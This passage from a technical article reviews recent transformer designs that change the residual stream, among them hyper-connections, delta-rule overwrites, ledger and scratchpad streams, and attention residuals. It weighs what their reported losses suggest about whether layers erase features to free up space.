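Alimaskina and colleagues suspect that the model leaves three extra streams mostly unused because of how training begins. All four streams start as identical copies. If one gains a small advantage, it grows faster and contributes more to what later sublayers read, which may bring it still more of the writes. So the model might leave the extra streams mostly unused even if the standard stream were badly short of space.

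To test this, they multiplied each copy by its own learned values, which started close to uniform. This spread the content more evenly across the streams and lowered perplexity in 15 of 16 comparisons, for example from 26.22 to 25.65 in the medium-sized model. It therefore seems more likely that the original model concentrated content on one stream because it failed to learn to use the others than because the others are useless.

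Hyper-connections can also help for reasons other than extra space. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) report that four streams lowered the loss by 0.032 in a 100-million-parameter model, 0.066 at 350 million and 0.086 at 1 billion. If those models also relied mostly on one stream, extra space can't explain much of the gain.

The mixing step could replace some erasure. In the constrained versions that Alimaskina and colleagues studied, mixing preserves the sum of the streams, so it can't delete anything, but it could move an old feature to a stream that later layers hardly read. The feature would then stop interfering with most of those layers without any component cancelling it. The models don't seem to do this much, since the streams barely mix in the deeper layers.

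### Replacing addition with an overwrite

To change a feature that is already in the stream, a standard sublayer has to estimate how much of it is there and output the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, build this comparison into the update itself:

h_next = h + β(v − k · h)k

The attention or MLP sublayer computes its output as usual, but the update uses only the direction of that output, a unit vector k. If h is the stream before normalisation, the dot product k · h gives the true amount that the stream already contains along k. Two small added parts of the model predict a target v, between 0 and 4, and a gate β, between 0 and 2. The update moves this amount towards v by β times the gap between them and leaves everything perpendicular to k unchanged.

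Suppose the stream is (1, 2, 0) and the sublayer's output is (0, 5, 0). The output's direction is (0, 1, 0), and the stream's component along it is 2. If the target is 0.5 and the gate is 0.8, the update adds 0.8 × (0.5 − 2) = −1.2 to the second coordinate, which gives (1, 0.8, 0). A gate of 1 would bring that coordinate to exactly 0.5, a gate of 0 would leave it at 2, and a gate of 1.5 would overshoot to −0.25.

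The same update can also correct an estimate, as in the earlier example, where a vector b for the riverbank has to replace a vector a for the financial meaning of "bank". Suppose a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, and k points along b − a. Before the update, the stream's component along k is −0.71. With a target of 0.71 and a gate of 1, the update turns a into b. If this operation improves a model, the improvement is therefore as consistent with correction as with clean-up.

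Zhang and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 49 billion tokens each. Some had a stream of the usual size and others had one four times as large.

| Model | Loss, 124 million parameters | Loss, 354 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.8543 | 2.6053 |
| Overwrite, usual stream | 2.8482 | 2.6039 |
| Overwrite, larger stream (best version) | 2.8299 | 2.5758 |

With the usual stream, the overwrite reduced the loss by only 0.0061 and 0.0014. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller difference could easily be noise. The smaller model also processed 12% fewer tokens per second during training. The wider stream brought much bigger gains, but those versions also have a learned step that compresses the stream before each sublayer reads it.

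In the most useful test of the explanations, Zhang and colleagues removed only the erase term, so the smaller model added βvk regardless of what the stream contained. The loss rose by 0.0126 with the usual stream and by 0.0077 with one of the larger streams. This fits the idea that layers erase to save space, since erasing should then be less valuable when there is more space. The test is one of the few direct comparisons, but it comes from four training runs, and the two designs differ in more than the size of the stream.

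The 0.0126 figure probably overstates how much erasure helps an ordinary transformer. Without the erase term, the model with the usual stream did worse than the standard one (2.8608 against 2.8543). A standard sublayer can produce an output of any length, but here the update discards that length and relies on the gate and the bounded target instead. The erase term may partly compensate for this restriction.

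The gates all start near 1, the setting for a full overwrite. Zhang and colleagues report trained gate values only for a model without the erase term, so their results don't show how a trained model with the term uses its gates. The average gate in the model they report was above 1.5 in 12 of its 24 sublayers, but the gate there only scales the writes, so a high value is not evidence of strong erasure. Even in the full design, a gate of 1 erases nothing if the target equals what the stream already contains. To measure erasure, researchers would need to record the whole correction, β(v − k · h).

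### An erasable scratchpad beside a ledger

In a standard transformer, the stream has to hold both intermediate results and the material for the final prediction. If layers erase intermediate results to keep them out of the prediction, giving the prediction its own channel should reduce the need for erasure. Vemula built a design of this kind, called Ledger Residuals. It has a scratchpad D, which sublayers can erase, and a ledger C, to which they can only add:

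D_next = D − e(k · D)k + w g(y)

C_next = C + c P(D_next)

Here y is the sublayer's output, and k is a learned direction to erase. The gates e, w and c control how much the sublayer erases, writes and commits to the ledger. The learned maps g and P start as the identity. Sublayers read the scratchpad with a little of the ledger mixed in. By the end of training, the unembedding reads only the ledger.

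Suppose the scratchpad contains (1, 2, 0). The sublayer erases 90% of the second coordinate and then writes (0, 0, 3), so the scratchpad becomes (1, 0.2, 3). With a commit gate of 0.5 and P still in its starting state, the ledger gains (0.5, 0.1, 1.5). If a later sublayer erases the 3 from the scratchpad, the 1.5 stays in the ledger.

This sublayer uses separate gates to remove one feature and write an unrelated one. *Deep Delta Learning* uses a single gate for both operations, which act along the same direction.

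Even with the ledger, layers still have some reason to clean up. The commit gate is a single number that applies to the whole scratchpad, so anything left there also enters the ledger unless P filters it out. The ledger is still a sum, so a later commit could cancel an earlier one.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters. At the smaller size, all the designs reached a perplexity of about 41, and at the larger size they ranged from 55.4 to 57.7. Vemula deliberately compared the models at matched loss, so the similar scores are little evidence for or against a benefit from erasing. The larger models' higher perplexity suggests that they were undertrained. Vemula doesn't report the learned erase gates, so it isn't known whether the models used the erase operation at all.

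This design did not get rid of massive activations, which formed in the same coordinate in both the ledger and the scratchpad. The largest coordinate in the ledger of the 290-million-parameter model was typically 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on committing made the large values more concentrated on the first token. This is slight evidence against the idea that a model has to keep such values away from its output. But the large values were far smaller than in Llama models and faded towards the last layer, so they may have done little harm there.

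### Letting later layers read old writes

Layer-Integrated Memory, described in *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), gives attention heads access to the residual stream as it was after every earlier layer. Each head computes its keys and values from a weighted average of all the earlier states, using learned weights, but still computes its queries from the current stream. In one version the weights are fixed after training, and in the other they depend on the token.

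The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 57.7% for the standard design, 57.6% for hyper-connections, 58.3% for the design with fixed weights and 58.4% for the design with weights that depend on the token.

These gains are small, but the weights show which layers the heads read. With fixed weights, layers 11 to 16 favoured the state after layer 10. With token-dependent weights, many middle layers took a substantial share from the first layer, and the last layer relied most on layers 2 to 4. Earlier states therefore contain information that is still useful near the end of the model but is harder to read from the current stream.

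Erasure would make old content harder to read, but so would dilution or interference from newer features. Gerasimov and colleagues also point out that their design lets a model discard information because later layers can retrieve it. Such a model may therefore erase more freely than a standard one, so its late layers may retrieve information that a standard model would not lose.

Attention residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced, go further and drop the running sum. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, describe how they work. The input to each sublayer is a weighted average of the token embedding and the separate outputs of all earlier sublayers:

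input = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is an earlier output. The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to one, and each sublayer calculates them by comparing its own learned vector with the normalised outputs.

With attention residuals, a sublayer can ignore a stale write by giving it a low weight, and later sublayers can still read that write. A sublayer can also partly undo an erasure. Suppose one sublayer writes 2 units of a feature and the next writes −1.8. In a standard transformer, later sublayers receive 0.2. Here, a later sublayer that gives the first write a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 0.1 receives 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

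If quick erasure wasted much useful information, models should benefit from being able to read earlier outputs directly. González-Martínez and colleagues compared two versions with 400 million parameters. In the full version, layers can read every earlier output. The block version divides the model's 24 layers into eight groups and adds up the outputs within each group, so later groups can read only the totals. If one layer writes a feature and the next layer in the group erases it, the total contains only what is left.

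The standard model had a loss of 2.544, the full version 2.513 and the block version 2.495. The block version did best even though it hid individual writes, which counts against the idea that the next layer often erases something that much later layers need. But this is only one comparison, and full access may be harder to learn to use. Layers in the full and block versions may also erase less than those in the standard model, which would leave little to recover.

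Luo, Cai and Hu noticed that a sublayer using attention residuals applies the same weights to the full width of the stream, even if some features are best read from early layers and others from recent ones. Their multi-head version splits the stream into slices and gives each slice its own weights.

| Model | Loss, 100 million parameters | Loss, 350 million | Loss, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.031 | 2.997 | 2.894 |
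| Attention residuals | 2.970 | 2.876 | 2.759 |
| Multi-head version | 2.969 | 2.848 | 2.754 |

Most of the gain comes from access to earlier outputs. Reading different slices from different layers adds only 0.001, 0.028 and 0.006. In a separate test on ordinary web text, however, the single-head version became worse than the standard model at 1 billion parameters, while the multi-head version kept its advantage. This gives some support to the idea that features remain useful for different lengths of time, although those runs set the starting weights differently, which may have affected the single-head version. Splitting the stream into 16 slices lost a third of the gain at 350 million parameters and half of it at 1 billion.

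Luo and colleagues think the main benefit is access to features that a standard transformer mixes into one sum. None of these losses can show whether the benefit comes from avoiding erasure or avoiding dilution, because a sublayer that reads an old output directly avoids both.

### Switching forgetting off

González-Martínez and colleagues propose Linear Depth Memory, which keeps the standard residual stream and adds a second memory. Each sublayer adds its output to the stream and also stores it in the memory under a key. Later sublayers retrieve old outputs with a query and add the result to what they read from the stream. With 400 million parameters, a model with this memory reached a loss of 2.491, compared with 2.544 for a standard model. With 1.5 billion, the losses were 2.214 and 2.250.

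The memory is a matrix that reproduces the stored outputs from their keys as accurately as possible. After each new write, the model recalculates the best fit. A learned forgetting factor λ reduces the importance of old outputs in this fit. If λ is the same in every sublayer, an output that is n sublayers old has a weight of

λⁿ

The factor λ starts at 0.99, which gives an output from 40 sublayers ago about 67% of the weight of a new one. If λ is 1, earlier outputs keep their full weight.

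González-Martínez and colleagues compared a memory that forgets with one that keeps everything, in models with 400 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. The loss was slightly lower without forgetting (2.5981, compared with 2.5987), but the difference is smaller than the 0.001 gap at which the researchers treat two learning rates as about equally good. Both versions did clearly better than the standard model, which had a loss of 2.6554.

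The result is hard to reconcile with the capacity explanation because this memory is crowded. It has 16 parts, each with keys only eight numbers long, so a part can generally reproduce at most eight outputs exactly. The model stores 49, counting the embedding. If old content did harm mainly by taking up space, forgetting some of it should have helped.

But the experiment switched off forgetting only in the added memory. Sublayers in both runs could still erase features from the residual stream. The forgetting factor fades all outputs of the same age within a part equally, so it can't remove a stale feature while keeping a useful one of the same age. A sublayer's query can also avoid stale content in the memory, whereas the sublayer always receives the whole residual stream. Forgetting may therefore be less useful in this memory than in the stream.

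The same study also compared two simpler ways to write to the memory. One adds each new output under its key. The other uses the delta rule, which first subtracts what the memory already returns for that key, much as *Deep Delta Learning* does in the residual stream. The loss was 2.6037 with adding and 2.6028 with the delta rule, so overwriting had almost no advantage in this test. It seemed to matter more when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the residual stream.

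When sublayers could read only the added memory and not the standard stream, the loss rose to 2.7296, well above the standard model's. The stream's running sum seems to do something that this memory can't, even though attention residuals work without a running sum.

### Measuring erasure in the altered models

Comparing losses can't show whether a wider stream or access to old writes makes layers erase less. Researchers could check by measuring how strongly neighbouring layers oppose each other in models that differ only in stream size. They would also need to follow individual writes with the projection ratio.

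Such measurements could also be made on large models. González-Martínez and colleagues note that three from 2026, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, use richer connections between layers than the standard residual stream. Models with attention residuals would be especially informative, because each sublayer can ignore an old write without anything removing it. If neighbouring layers in such a model still cancelled each other's outputs as much as they do in Llama, a need to clear space would be an unlikely explanation for the cancellation.
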